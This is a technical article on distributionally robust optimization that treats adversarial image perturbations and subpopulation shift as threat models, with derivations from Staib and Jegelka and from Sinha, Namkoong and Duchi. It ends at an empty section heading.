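# Adversarial perturbations and subpopulation shift as two threat models in distributionally robust learning

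## Training against a set of possible test distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to choose a model's parameters so that it performs as well as possible under the worst probability distribution in a chosen set. Operations researchers developed it for decisions, such as how much stock to order, that depend on probabilities that aren't known exactly. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the second half of the 2010s because models that do well on data like their training data often do badly when the data change. They have concentrated on two kinds of change. In the first, an adversary moves data points a short way, for instance by altering an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. In the second, the mix of the population shifts, so that a group with a small share of the training data makes up most or all of the test data.

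### Average loss and what it leaves out

In supervised learning, each example $z$ pairs an input $x$ (such as a picture or a recording) with a correct label $y$ (the object in the picture or the words in the recording). A model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the label from $x$, and a loss function $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If examples come from a distribution $P_0$, the goal is to find parameters $\theta$ with a small expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta; Z)]$, the average loss over examples drawn from $P_0$.

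Nobody knows $P_0$. What a developer has is $n$ examples from it, and these define the empirical distribution $\hat{P}_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each of them and none anywhere else. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimizes the average loss on those examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

With enough data, a low average loss on the training examples is usually good evidence of a low expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. But the test distribution may differ from the training distribution. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of engineers who train a model in a simulator because real-world data cost too much. The simulator only approximates the world, and the world keeps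 changing after training ends.

An average can also hide poor performance on part of the population when the training and test distributions are the same. Suppose that 95% of the words a speech recognizer hears come from speakers with the majority accent, and it gets 4% of those words wrong and 40% of the rest. Its overall error rate is only 5.8%. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern representation disparity and attribute it to the objective of minimizing average loss, because reducing a small group's loss lowers the average only slightly.

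A toy problem adapted from one of theirs illustrates the trade-off. Each user is at −1 or +1 on a line, the model is a single number $\theta$, and a user at $z$ incurs the loss $(\theta - z)^2$. With 90% of users at −1, ERM picks the overall mean, $\theta = -0.8$. The average loss is 0.36, but the loss is 0.04 for each user at −1 and 3.24 for each user at +1. If the proportions flip at test time, so that 90% of users are at +1, the same model has an average loss of 2.92.

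Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. Hashimoto and colleagues studied a setting where users who get poor results tend to leave, and the next version of the model trains on whoever remains. They simulated a classifier serving two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. One group lost a few users by chance, retraining then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost no users left.

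### The objective and its guarantee

DRO replaces the single distribution by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the set of possible test distributions over which to take the worst case. (Operations researchers often call it an ambiguity set.) The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

For a given $\theta$, the supremum is the largest expected loss under any distribution in $\mathcal{P}$, or the least upper bound if no distribution attains it. The outer minimization picks the $\theta$ for which this worst value is lowest. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only $\hat{P}_n$, the objective reduces to ERM.

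In the toy problem, let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every possible mix of users at −1 and +1. For any $\theta$, the worst mix puts everybody at whichever point is farther away, so the midpoint, $\theta = 0$, minimizes the worst-case loss. Its loss is 1 under every mix. The ERM solution has a worst-case loss of 3.24, but its average loss on the original mix is 0.36.

The guarantee follows directly. If the test distribution $Q$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, then

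$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

For any model, however it was trained, the worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions is an upper bound on the expected loss under each distribution in the set. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the DRO solution, which minimizes this worst-case loss, provides the smallest such bound available.

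They also point out that DRO is not guaranteed to beat ERM on shifts other than the worst one. In the toy problem, ERM has the lower average loss when fewer than 30% of test users are at +1, so someone who expects a mild shift might reasonably prefer it.

The guarantee also holds only for distributions in $\mathcal{P}$. Suppose the test users are all at +1.5. No mix of −1 and +1 describes that population, and the robust model $\theta = 0$ has a loss of 2.25 on it, more than double its worst-case loss over $\mathcal{P}$. This does not contradict the guarantee, because $\mathcal{P}$ covers changes in the mix of users but not changes in their positions.

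Most of the modelling in DRO goes into choosing the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which serves as the threat model because it specifies which changes to the data the guarantee covers. A set that is too small leaves out the change that actually happens, while one that is too large gives a valid but useless bound. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution, the worst case puts all its probability on the most damaging possible example, and training focuses on that example at the expense of all others. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) stress that $\mathcal{P}$ determines both how useful the guarantee is and whether the worst case can be computed. For neural networks, computing the exact worst-case loss is often infeasible, and a developer can then guarantee only a provable upper bound on it.

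Since $P_0$ is unknown, practitioners usually build $\mathcal{P}$ as a neighbourhood of the empirical distribution $\hat{P}_n$, so whether $\mathcal{P}$ contains the test distribution depends partly on how well the sample represents the population. Anderson and colleagues note that if the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain $P_0$, the DRO value also bounds the expected loss on new data from $P_0$. The method therefore guards against overfitting even where no shift occurs.

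### Moving points and changing weights

A distribution assigns a weight to each of its points. We can change the distribution by moving the points or changing their weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled correctly. They shifted its pixel values by an amount that matches the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon. An adversary who does this to every picture in the test set moves each point a short distance without changing its weight.

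A company might train a speech recognizer on the general public and then evaluate it only on speakers with a minority accent. Those speakers made up perhaps 2% of the training population, but they make up 100% of the test population. This shift changes the weights on the data points without altering the recordings themselves.

Recent speech recognizers still make more errors on some accents than on others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The gap in word error rate, averaged over the systems, ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish against standard southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English), and it shrank by a statistically significant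 amount in only two of the eight datasets. Such gaps barely affect corpus-wide averages. In VoxPopuli, a multilingual corpus that some developers use for testing, accented English accounts for 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours, so an extra 26 points of error confined to those hours would raise the overall average by about 0.4 points.

The example is a pure change of weights only if the training population included speakers with that accent. If a recognizer's developers never collected any Nkore-accented English, one of the varieties Metzger and colleagues tested, then a test set with such speech contains new points that no reweighting of the training data could supply.

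Researchers measure how far points have moved with the Wasserstein distance, the least average transport cost of turning one distribution into another. They measure changes in weights with density ratios, which give the factor by which each example's probability has changed. Sinha and colleagues note that sets limiting density ratios suit problems where the possible data points are fixed, whereas a Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains distributions over unseen data. For example, reweighting unaltered photographs cannot produce the altered panda image.

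### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimizer to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network output a different label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including networks trained on different data. Random noise is far less harmful. A classifier still labeled about half of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them barely readable, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero.

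Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast way to generate adversarial examples. Their method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then changes every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Each change is small, but the effects add up across thousands of pixels. Because the method needs only one gradient computation, a developer can generate new adversarial examples throughout training and mix them with clean ones, which is called adversarial training. For one digit classifier, this cut the error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, with $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the full brightness range, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit comes from using perturbations that raise the loss,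 not from adding noise alone.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the recipe into an explicit objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta; (x + \delta, y))\Big].$$

The inner maximization describes a pointwise adversary, who may move each input independently by at most $\epsilon$. Solving it means attacking the model, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand that attack. If the objective is close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation succeeds. Like the earlier guarantee, this one is conditional, and it does not cover larger perturbations or other kinds of change.

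In practice, training only approximates the worst perturbation. The loss has many local peaks as a function of $\delta$, and Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation is computationally intractable in general for networks with ReLU activation. Mądry and colleagues instead use repeated gradient steps to increase the loss. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse perturbations, but not proof that none exist.

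Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, now reaches 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The same model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel found that all 186 robust models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024, are less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model.

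### Origins

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea to Herbert Scarf. In 1958 he studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand and orders stock for the worst distribution consistent with them. Robust optimization, a related approach that dates from 1973, uses no probabilities and plans for the worst single value of each unknown quantity, which often makes its solutions too cautious. Early distributionally robust optimization used only sets like Scarf's. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so these sets always contain implausible ones, however much data is collected.

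Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues instead built the set around observed frequencies in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011; published in *Management Science* in 2013). Their set contains every probability vector within a certain divergence of those frequencies. They wanted the set to agree with the data, have a statistical meaning, and lead to a solvable problem. It is a confidence region for the true probabilities, and its radius shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of observations $N$ grows.

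Most later work in machine learning does not shrink the radius as the sample grows. Ben-Tal and colleagues were uncertain about one fixed distribution, and more data would resolve that uncertainty. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed because they expect the test distribution to differ from the training distribution however large the sample is. In 2018, both they and Hashimoto and colleagues applied sets of reweightings to minority groups, building on statistical work from 2016.

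The adversarial training objective averages a separate worst case for each image, whereas DRO takes a single worst case over whole distributions. Anderson and colleagues credit Staib and Jegelka, along with Sinha and colleagues, with observing that distributional robustness nevertheless generalizes adversarial robustness.

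## Adversarial perturbations as a set of nearby distributions: Staib and Jegelka

In their 2017 workshop paper *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka explained how adversarial training fits into DRO. If an adversary perturbs every image in a dataset, the perturbed images form a new distribution that is close to the original in Wasserstein distance. Adversarial training is therefore DRO over a particular set of nearby distributions. They also proposed training against larger sets, hoping that robustness on the training data would then carry over to new data.

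### Couplings and Wasserstein balls

A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ over pairs $(z, z')$ in which $z$ has distribution $P$ and $z'$ has distribution $Q$. It can be read as a plan for moving probability that specifies how much of the probability at $z$ goes to each $z'$. A plan may split the probability at one point among several destinations. A transport map is a plan that sends all the probability at each $z$ to a single point $T(z)$.

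Given a distance $d$ between points, the $p$-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 1$, this is the least average distance that the probability has to move. Larger values of $p$ penalize long moves more heavily. At $p = \infty$ only the longest move counts, so $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the smallest $r$ such that some plan moves essentially no probability farther than $r$.

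The Wasserstein distance is small when everyone moves slightly, but large when the mix of distant groups changes a lot. In the earlier toy population, 90% of users are at −1 and 10% are at +1. If every user moves 0.1 to the right, $W_p = 0.1$ for every $p$. If the two shares swap instead, 80% of the probability has to travel a distance of 2, so $W_1 = 1.6$, $W_2 \approx 1.79$ and $W_\infty = 2$.

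The Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the data is the set of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(\hat{P}_n, Q) \le \epsilon$. For finite $p$, some of the probability can move farther than $\epsilon$. If a share $s$ moves a distance of at least $r$, it contributes at least $s r^p$ to $W_p^p$, which is at most $\epsilon^p$, so $s$ is at most $(\epsilon/r)^p$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, up to 20% of the probability can move a distance of 0.5 when $p = 1$, up to 4% when $p = 2$, and none when $p = \infty$.

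Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate why a Wasserstein ball suits small movements. They compared how often each grey level occurs in a photograph, a copy with reduced contrast and a version too dark to show much detail. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the frequencies of each level separately, and by this measure the dark version is closer to the low-contrast copy than the original is (2.33 against 5.05). A Kullback-Leibler ball around the low-contrast copy that is large enough to contain the original would therefore also contain the dark version. Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar neighbouring grey levels look and reverses the order, with the original at 30.7 and the dark version at 84.0.

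In classification, each point has an input and a label, so the modeller has to define a distance between labels as well as between inputs. Staib and Jegelka's adversary perturbs only the inputs, which amounts to setting the distance between different labels to infinity. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) point out in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* that every distribution in the ball then has exactly the same label proportions as the training data.

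### The pointwise adversary lies inside the ball

Write $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Staib and Jegelka's Proposition 3.1 holds for any fixed parameters $\theta$, any distribution $P$ and any $p$ from 1 to $\infty$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in B_\epsilon(x)} \ell(\theta;(\tilde{x},y))\Big] \;\le\; \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

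with equality when $p = \infty$. The left side is the loss under the pointwise adversary, and the right side is the DRO loss over the Wasserstein ball.

To prove the inequality, let $T(x,y)$ be the input in $B_\epsilon(x)$ with the highest loss. Moving every $x$ to $T(x,y)$ and keeping the labels gives a distribution $\hat{Q}$. Each example then has the maximum loss that the pointwise adversary could cause, so the expected loss under $\hat{Q}$ equals the left side.

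We still have to check that $\hat{Q}$ belongs to the ball. The map $T$ is one plan for turning $P$ into $\hat{Q}$, and the cheapest plan costs no more than this one. Since $T$ never moves an input farther than $\epsilon$,

$$W_p(P,\hat{Q})^p \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[d(x,T(x,y))^p\big] \;\le\; \epsilon^p.$$

So $\hat{Q}$ is one of the distributions in the supremum on the right side, which is therefore at least as large as the loss under $\hat{Q}$.

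The same map shows that $W_\infty(P,\hat{Q}) \le \epsilon$, which gives the inequality for $p = \infty$. Conversely, if $Q$ is within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of $P$, some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ while moving essentially no probability farther than $\epsilon$. Probability that starts at $(x,y)$ therefore ends inside $B_\epsilon(x)$, where the loss never exceeds the pointwise maximum, so the adversary gains nothing by splitting that probability among several inputs. Averaging over the starting points shows that the expected loss under $Q$ is at most the left side.

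The objective of Mądry and colleagues is thus exactly DRO over a $W_\infty$ ball. Since $W_p$ increases with $p$, the ball for a finite $p$ contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius and usually many other distributions. A model with a low worst-case loss over any of these balls therefore also has a low loss against the pointwise adversary, but the reverse does not hold for finite $p$.

### One budget for the whole dataset

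Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, and their distances to the nearest misclassified input are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6. A pointwise adversary that can move each image by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ can cause errors on two of the five, an error rate of 40%. Moving the other three within this limit causes no errors.

An adversary limited by $W_2$ has to keep the mean squared distance at or below 0.01, so the squared distances for the five images can total at most 0.05. Moving the nearest three across the boundary uses 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.035 of that total and brings the error rate to 60%. The remaining 0.015 is a sixth of the squared distance needed to move the fourth image. The adversary can therefore move a sixth of that image's probability to a misclassified input and leave the rest where it was, which makes the worst-case error rate 63.3%. The image at 0.6 doesn't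 move. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst case has this greedy form whenever the adversary only wants to push as much probability as possible across a boundary.

For losses that vary smoothly with the input, Staib and Jegelka's Lemma 3.1, a simplified version of a result by Gao and Kleywegt, replaces the search over distributions by a search over perturbed datasets:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;(\tilde{x}_i,y_i)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d(\tilde{x}_i,x_i)^p \le \epsilon^p.$$

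If moving an input by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$, this maximum is at most $LD/n$ below the true DRO loss, where $D$ bounds how far a single point moves.

The shortfall comes from splitting an example's probability among several destinations. Once the possible destinations of each example are fixed, dividing the probability among them is a linear program with one shared budget, so some optimal solution splits at most one example. That example carries only $1/n$ of the probability, so forbidding the split changes the average loss by at most $LD/n$, which is negligible for a large dataset.

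Gao and Kleywegt prove this bound under a condition that the simplified lemma omits, and without it there may be no finite $D$. One example is a single data point at 0 on the non-negative real line, with $p = 1$ and loss $\max(0, x - 1)$. The adversary can move a share $s$ of the probability to the distant point $\epsilon/s$, for an expected loss of $\epsilon - s$. Moving a smaller share farther always increases this loss, so no worst-case distribution exists. Images don't have this problem because pixel values have a limited range.

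### Training with stored budgets

Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs and $\tilde{X}$ the matrix of perturbed inputs. Researchers usually measure the change to one image with an $\ell_q$ norm, most often $\ell_\infty$ (the largest change to any pixel) or $\ell_2$ (ordinary Euclidean distance). The budget constraint then becomes a bound on a mixed norm, which takes the $\ell_q$ norm of each column and combines the results with a $p$-norm:

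$$\|\tilde{X}-X\|_{p,q} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|_q^p\Big)^{1/p} \le n^{1/p}\epsilon.$$

This constraint ties all the training examples together, while neural networks train on small batches. Staib and Jegelka considered replacing the constraint by a penalty, as Sinha and colleagues do, but no formula gives the penalty that corresponds to a chosen $\epsilon$. They kept the constraint and let each batch redistribute its own part of the budget:

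1. Give every training example a budget $\epsilon_i = \epsilon$.
2. Draw a batch $S$ and combine its budgets into $\epsilon_S = \big(\sum_{i\in S}\epsilon_i^p\big)^{1/p}$.
3. Search for perturbed inputs that raise the batch's average loss as much as possible while $\|\tilde{X}_S - X_S\|_{p,q} \le \epsilon_S$.
4. Set each $\epsilon_i$ in the batch to the distance that example $i$ has just moved.
5. Update $\theta$ with the gradient of the loss on the perturbed batch, and return to step 2.

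If the search in step 3 uses all of $\epsilon_S$, the sum of the $\epsilon_i^p$ stays at $n\epsilon^p$, so the dataset stays on the boundary of the constraint. The algorithm stores one number per example and no perturbed images. These numbers also indicate which examples are easiest to attack.

The fast variant carries out step 3 in one go by treating the loss as linear in the input. Let $c_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to input $i$. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best direction is the sign of $c_i$ in every pixel, as in the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and a step of size $\epsilon_i$ raises the linearized loss by $\epsilon_i\|c_i\|_1$, where $\|c_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Maximizing the total gain within the shared budget gives

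$$\epsilon_i \propto \|c_i\|_1^{1/(p-1)}.$$

With $p = 2$, an example whose gradient is ten times larger gets ten times the budget. With $p = 7$, it gets about 1.5 times the budget, and as $p$ goes to infinity, all budgets become equal and the step becomes the ordinary one-step attack. The formula requires $p > 1$. It takes about as much computation as one-step adversarial training, since both need one gradient with respect to each input.

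The slower variant uses the Frank-Wolfe method. It solves the same linearized problem repeatedly, each time moving part of the way from the current perturbation towards the solution. Because the permitted set is convex, every intermediate point stays inside it. The method therefore never has to project back onto the mixed-norm ball, which is awkward to implement on a GPU. The method has a known convergence rate even for non-convex losses, but only within a batch. For the scheme that moves from batch to batch, Staib and Jegelka observed that the adversary's objective rose at every iteration when they held $\theta$ fixed. They knew of stronger guarantees only for problems with linear constraints or no constraints.

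### The MNIST experiments

Staib and Jegelka tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network in six ways: by ERM, by one-step and iterated adversarial training, by the fast and Frank-Wolfe variants of their algorithm with $p = 2$, and by the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues. The adversaries with an explicit limit had $\epsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of the brightness range, and the iterated adversaries took 15 steps. They then attacked each network on test images with an iterated pointwise adversary, at strengths from 0 to 0.2.

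ERM did worst, as expected, and iterated adversarial training did best. The Frank-Wolfe variant beat both the fast variant and the penalty method, which performed about equally well, but it did not clearly improve on one-step adversarial training. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the fast variant used batches of 512 while the others used 128, and the penalty method used a different optimizer and activation function. The penalty method also measured perturbations in $\ell_2$, while the attack limited the change to each pixel. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, however, the penalty method still lagged and iterated adversarial training still came first.

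Training against the stronger adversary therefore produced a weaker defence. Staib and Jegelka suggest two reasons. Their algorithm may not have found the best solution of its own objective, or training against the distributional adversary may limit the damage from that adversary even though this raises the pointwise loss. The second reason follows naturally from Proposition 3.1. Adversarial training minimizes the pointwise loss, while DRO at the same $\epsilon$ minimizes an upper bound on it, and the test measured pointwise robustness. The paper does not test against a Wasserstein adversary, where one would expect DRO to do better.

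Staib and Jegelka also trained the fast variant with $p$ = 2, 3, 4 and 7. As $p$ grew, its test error approached that of one-step adversarial training, and the stored budgets $\epsilon_i$ concentrated around 0.1. This agrees with the theory, but the one-step formula already makes the budgets more similar as $p$ rises, so the result is more a check on the implementation than independent evidence.

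Training with the fast variant was also unstable when batches were small. Among batch sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, the smaller ones led to poor accuracy even on unaltered digits. Staib and Jegelka explain that the algorithm has to find a good budget for every training example, and does so faster when it can update more of them at once. In small batches, it can move budget between only a few examples at a time.

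### From the training set to the population

Adversarial training minimizes a worst-case loss on the training images, which can be much lower than the loss on new images. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, report that networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 can make almost no errors on perturbed training images but misclassify up to 44.19% of perturbed test images. With ordinary training, the error rate on unaltered test images is about 4%. Tian and Mao also froze the perturbations at different stages of adversarial training and trained new networks on the perturbed images in the ordinary way. As the gap between training and test error grew, the new networks' error on test images perturbed in the same way rose from 3.6% to 23.89%, so the perturbed data had become harder to generalize from. They found no such gap on MNIST. Staib and Jegelka's experiments therefore had little chance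 of showing this kind of benefit.

The theoretical case for such a benefit rests on the triangle inequality. Suppose the training sample lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the population, so that $W_p(\hat{P}_n, P_0) \le \epsilon_1$. Any distribution within $\epsilon_2$ of $P_0$ then lies within $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ of $\hat{P}_n$. Combined with Proposition 3.1, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in B_{\epsilon_2}(x)} \ell(\theta;(\tilde{x},y))\Big] \;\le \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P_0,Q)\le\epsilon_2}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;\le \sup_{Q:\,W_p(\hat{P}_n,Q)\le\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

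A low DRO loss on the training data, with a radius of $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$, would guarantee robustness to perturbations of size $\epsilon_2$ on the whole population. The argument is correct, but its usefulness depends on how small $\epsilon_1$ is, and Staib and Jegelka say only that the distance becomes small when $n$ is large enough.

In high dimension, "large enough" is out of reach. For data in a $d$-dimensional unit cube with $d \ge 3$, the textbook *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that the expected $W_1$ distance between sample and population is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,n^{-1/d}$, and that no better rate holds in general. By comparison, the error of an ordinary average shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. At the rate $n^{-1/d}$, halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as much data. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so the factor $n^{-1/d}$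 is about 0.986, compared with 1 for a single image. Halving it would take about $10^{236}$ times as many images.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a geometric reason. In high dimension, balls of equal radius around the $n$ sample points together miss most of the population unless that radius is large, and all the probability they miss has to travel at least that radius to reach a sample point. Choosing the points more cleverly does not help much, because the lower bound that Weed and Bach (2017) prove in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* applies to any distribution on at most $n$ points. A larger $p$ does not help either, since $W_p$ is never smaller than $W_1$.

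Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, which can improve the rate. Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. If digits occupied a 15-dimensional set, halving the distance would still take about 33,000 times as much data. If $\epsilon_1$ is much larger than the perturbations of interest, the training ball contains images altered so heavily that their labels no longer make sense, and the bound is too loose to help.

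Labels cause a separate difficulty. If examples with different labels are infinitely far apart, every distribution at a finite distance from the sample has the sample's label proportions. A random sample almost never matches the population's proportions exactly, and it cannot if there are two equally common classes and an odd number of examples. So $\epsilon_1$, taken literally, is usually infinite in Staib and Jegelka's setting. Making the distance between differently labeled examples finite removes the problem, but for finite $p$ it also lets the adversary mislabel some of the data.

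However, the ball does not always need to contain the population. The Wasserstein distance between sample and population is small only if every function that changes slowly with the input has a similar average on both, but bounding a model's loss requires this only for the losses of the models under consideration. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use this to prove a better result for linear models with suitably bounded weights. For these models, the DRO loss bounds the expected loss on new data with a radius that shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the radius takes about four times as much data in any dimension. Their theorem concerns unperturbed data from $P_0$ and does not cover neural networks.

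Another option is to measure the distance between distributions more coarsely. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in $W^{-{\alpha}, p}$* (2025) obtains a rate of $C_d/\sqrt{n}$ with distances that give less weight to fine detail, although the constant $C_d$ still depends on the dimension. Staib and Jegelka (2019) turned to a kernel-based distance in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*.

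Even with a small $\epsilon_1$, the triangle argument needs an upper bound on the DRO loss over the training ball. Staib and Jegelka's algorithm searches for damaging perturbations, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst case. Proposition 3.1 establishes which of two adversaries is stronger against a given network but does not quantify the damage either can do. The paper computes no certificate for any trained network.

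## Training and certifying with a transport penalty: Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

Staib and Jegelka fixed the size of the Wasserstein ball and searched for damaging distributions inside it, so they couldn't tell how much worse the true worst case was. Working at the same time, Sinha and colleagues gave up direct control over the size of the ball and instead penalized the adversary for moving data. The adversary moves each example to wherever the loss minus the penalty is highest. If the penalty is large enough and the loss is smooth, gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation of every example, which yields an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

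A large transport penalty keeps the perturbations small, and the guarantees cover only small perturbations. The first version of the paper, which Staib and Jegelka cite, had the title *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Sinha and colleagues published a later version at ICLR under a title that begins *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness*, and in the abstract they claim "moderate levels of robustness".

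### A price instead of a budget

Let $c(z, z_0) \ge 0$ be the cost of moving an example from $z_0$ to $z$, with $c(z_0, z_0) = 0$. The transport cost $W_c(P,Q)$ is the minimum average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$ over all transport plans. Sinha and colleagues mostly use the squared Euclidean distance for $c$, which makes $W_c$ the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance. The set of distributions with $W_c(P,Q) \le \rho$ is then the $W_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon = \sqrt{\rho}$.

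For classification they define

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\|_2^2 + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, and $\infty \cdot 0$ counts as 0. Changing a label costs an infinite amount, so the adversary only ever changes inputs. The same device can confine the adversary to part of an input. If changing any pixel outside a small square costs $\infty$, the adversary can do no more than put a sticker there.

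For a neural network, nobody knows how to compute the worst-case loss over a ball of arbitrary radius $\rho$ efficiently. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the constraint by a penalty $\gamma \ge 0$ on the transport cost. The penalized problem splits into a separate problem for each example:

$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] - \gamma W_c(P,\hat{P}_n)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)], \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) = \sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\}.$$

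Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi call $\phi_\gamma$ the robust surrogate, and training minimizes its average instead of the average loss. The adversary moves an image farther only while each extra unit of transport cost adds at least $\gamma$ to the loss, so a high $\gamma$ keeps movements short. Because $\gamma$ is fixed, the adversary can perturb each image independently, and training works with ordinary small batches. With a fixed total budget, moving one image farther leaves less for the others, which is why Staib and Jegelka had to store a budget for every example.

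A duality result connects the two formulations. For a continuous loss and cost, any distribution $Q$ and any $\rho > 0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\}.$$

Certification needs only the inequality "$\le$", which has a short proof. By the definition of the surrogate, $\ell(\theta;z) \le \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) + \gamma c(z,z_0)$ for every pair of points. For any $P$ in the ball, we average both sides over an optimal transport plan from $Q$ to $P$ (or one arbitrarily close to optimal). The left side becomes the expected loss under $P$, and the right side becomes $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$ plus $\gamma$ times the average of $c$ under the plan. That average is at most $\rho$, so $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma] + \gamma\rho$ is a valid upper bound for every $\gamma$.

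The equality means that the best choice of $\gamma$ leaves no gap. Sinha and colleagues credit this result to Blanchet and Murthy and give a simpler proof for convex costs. The proof uses the fact that $W_c(P,Q)$ is convex in $P$ and that $Q$ itself lies strictly inside the ball, at cost zero. Under these conditions, standard theory shows that a penalty can replace the constraint without changing the optimal value.

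### A one-dimensional example

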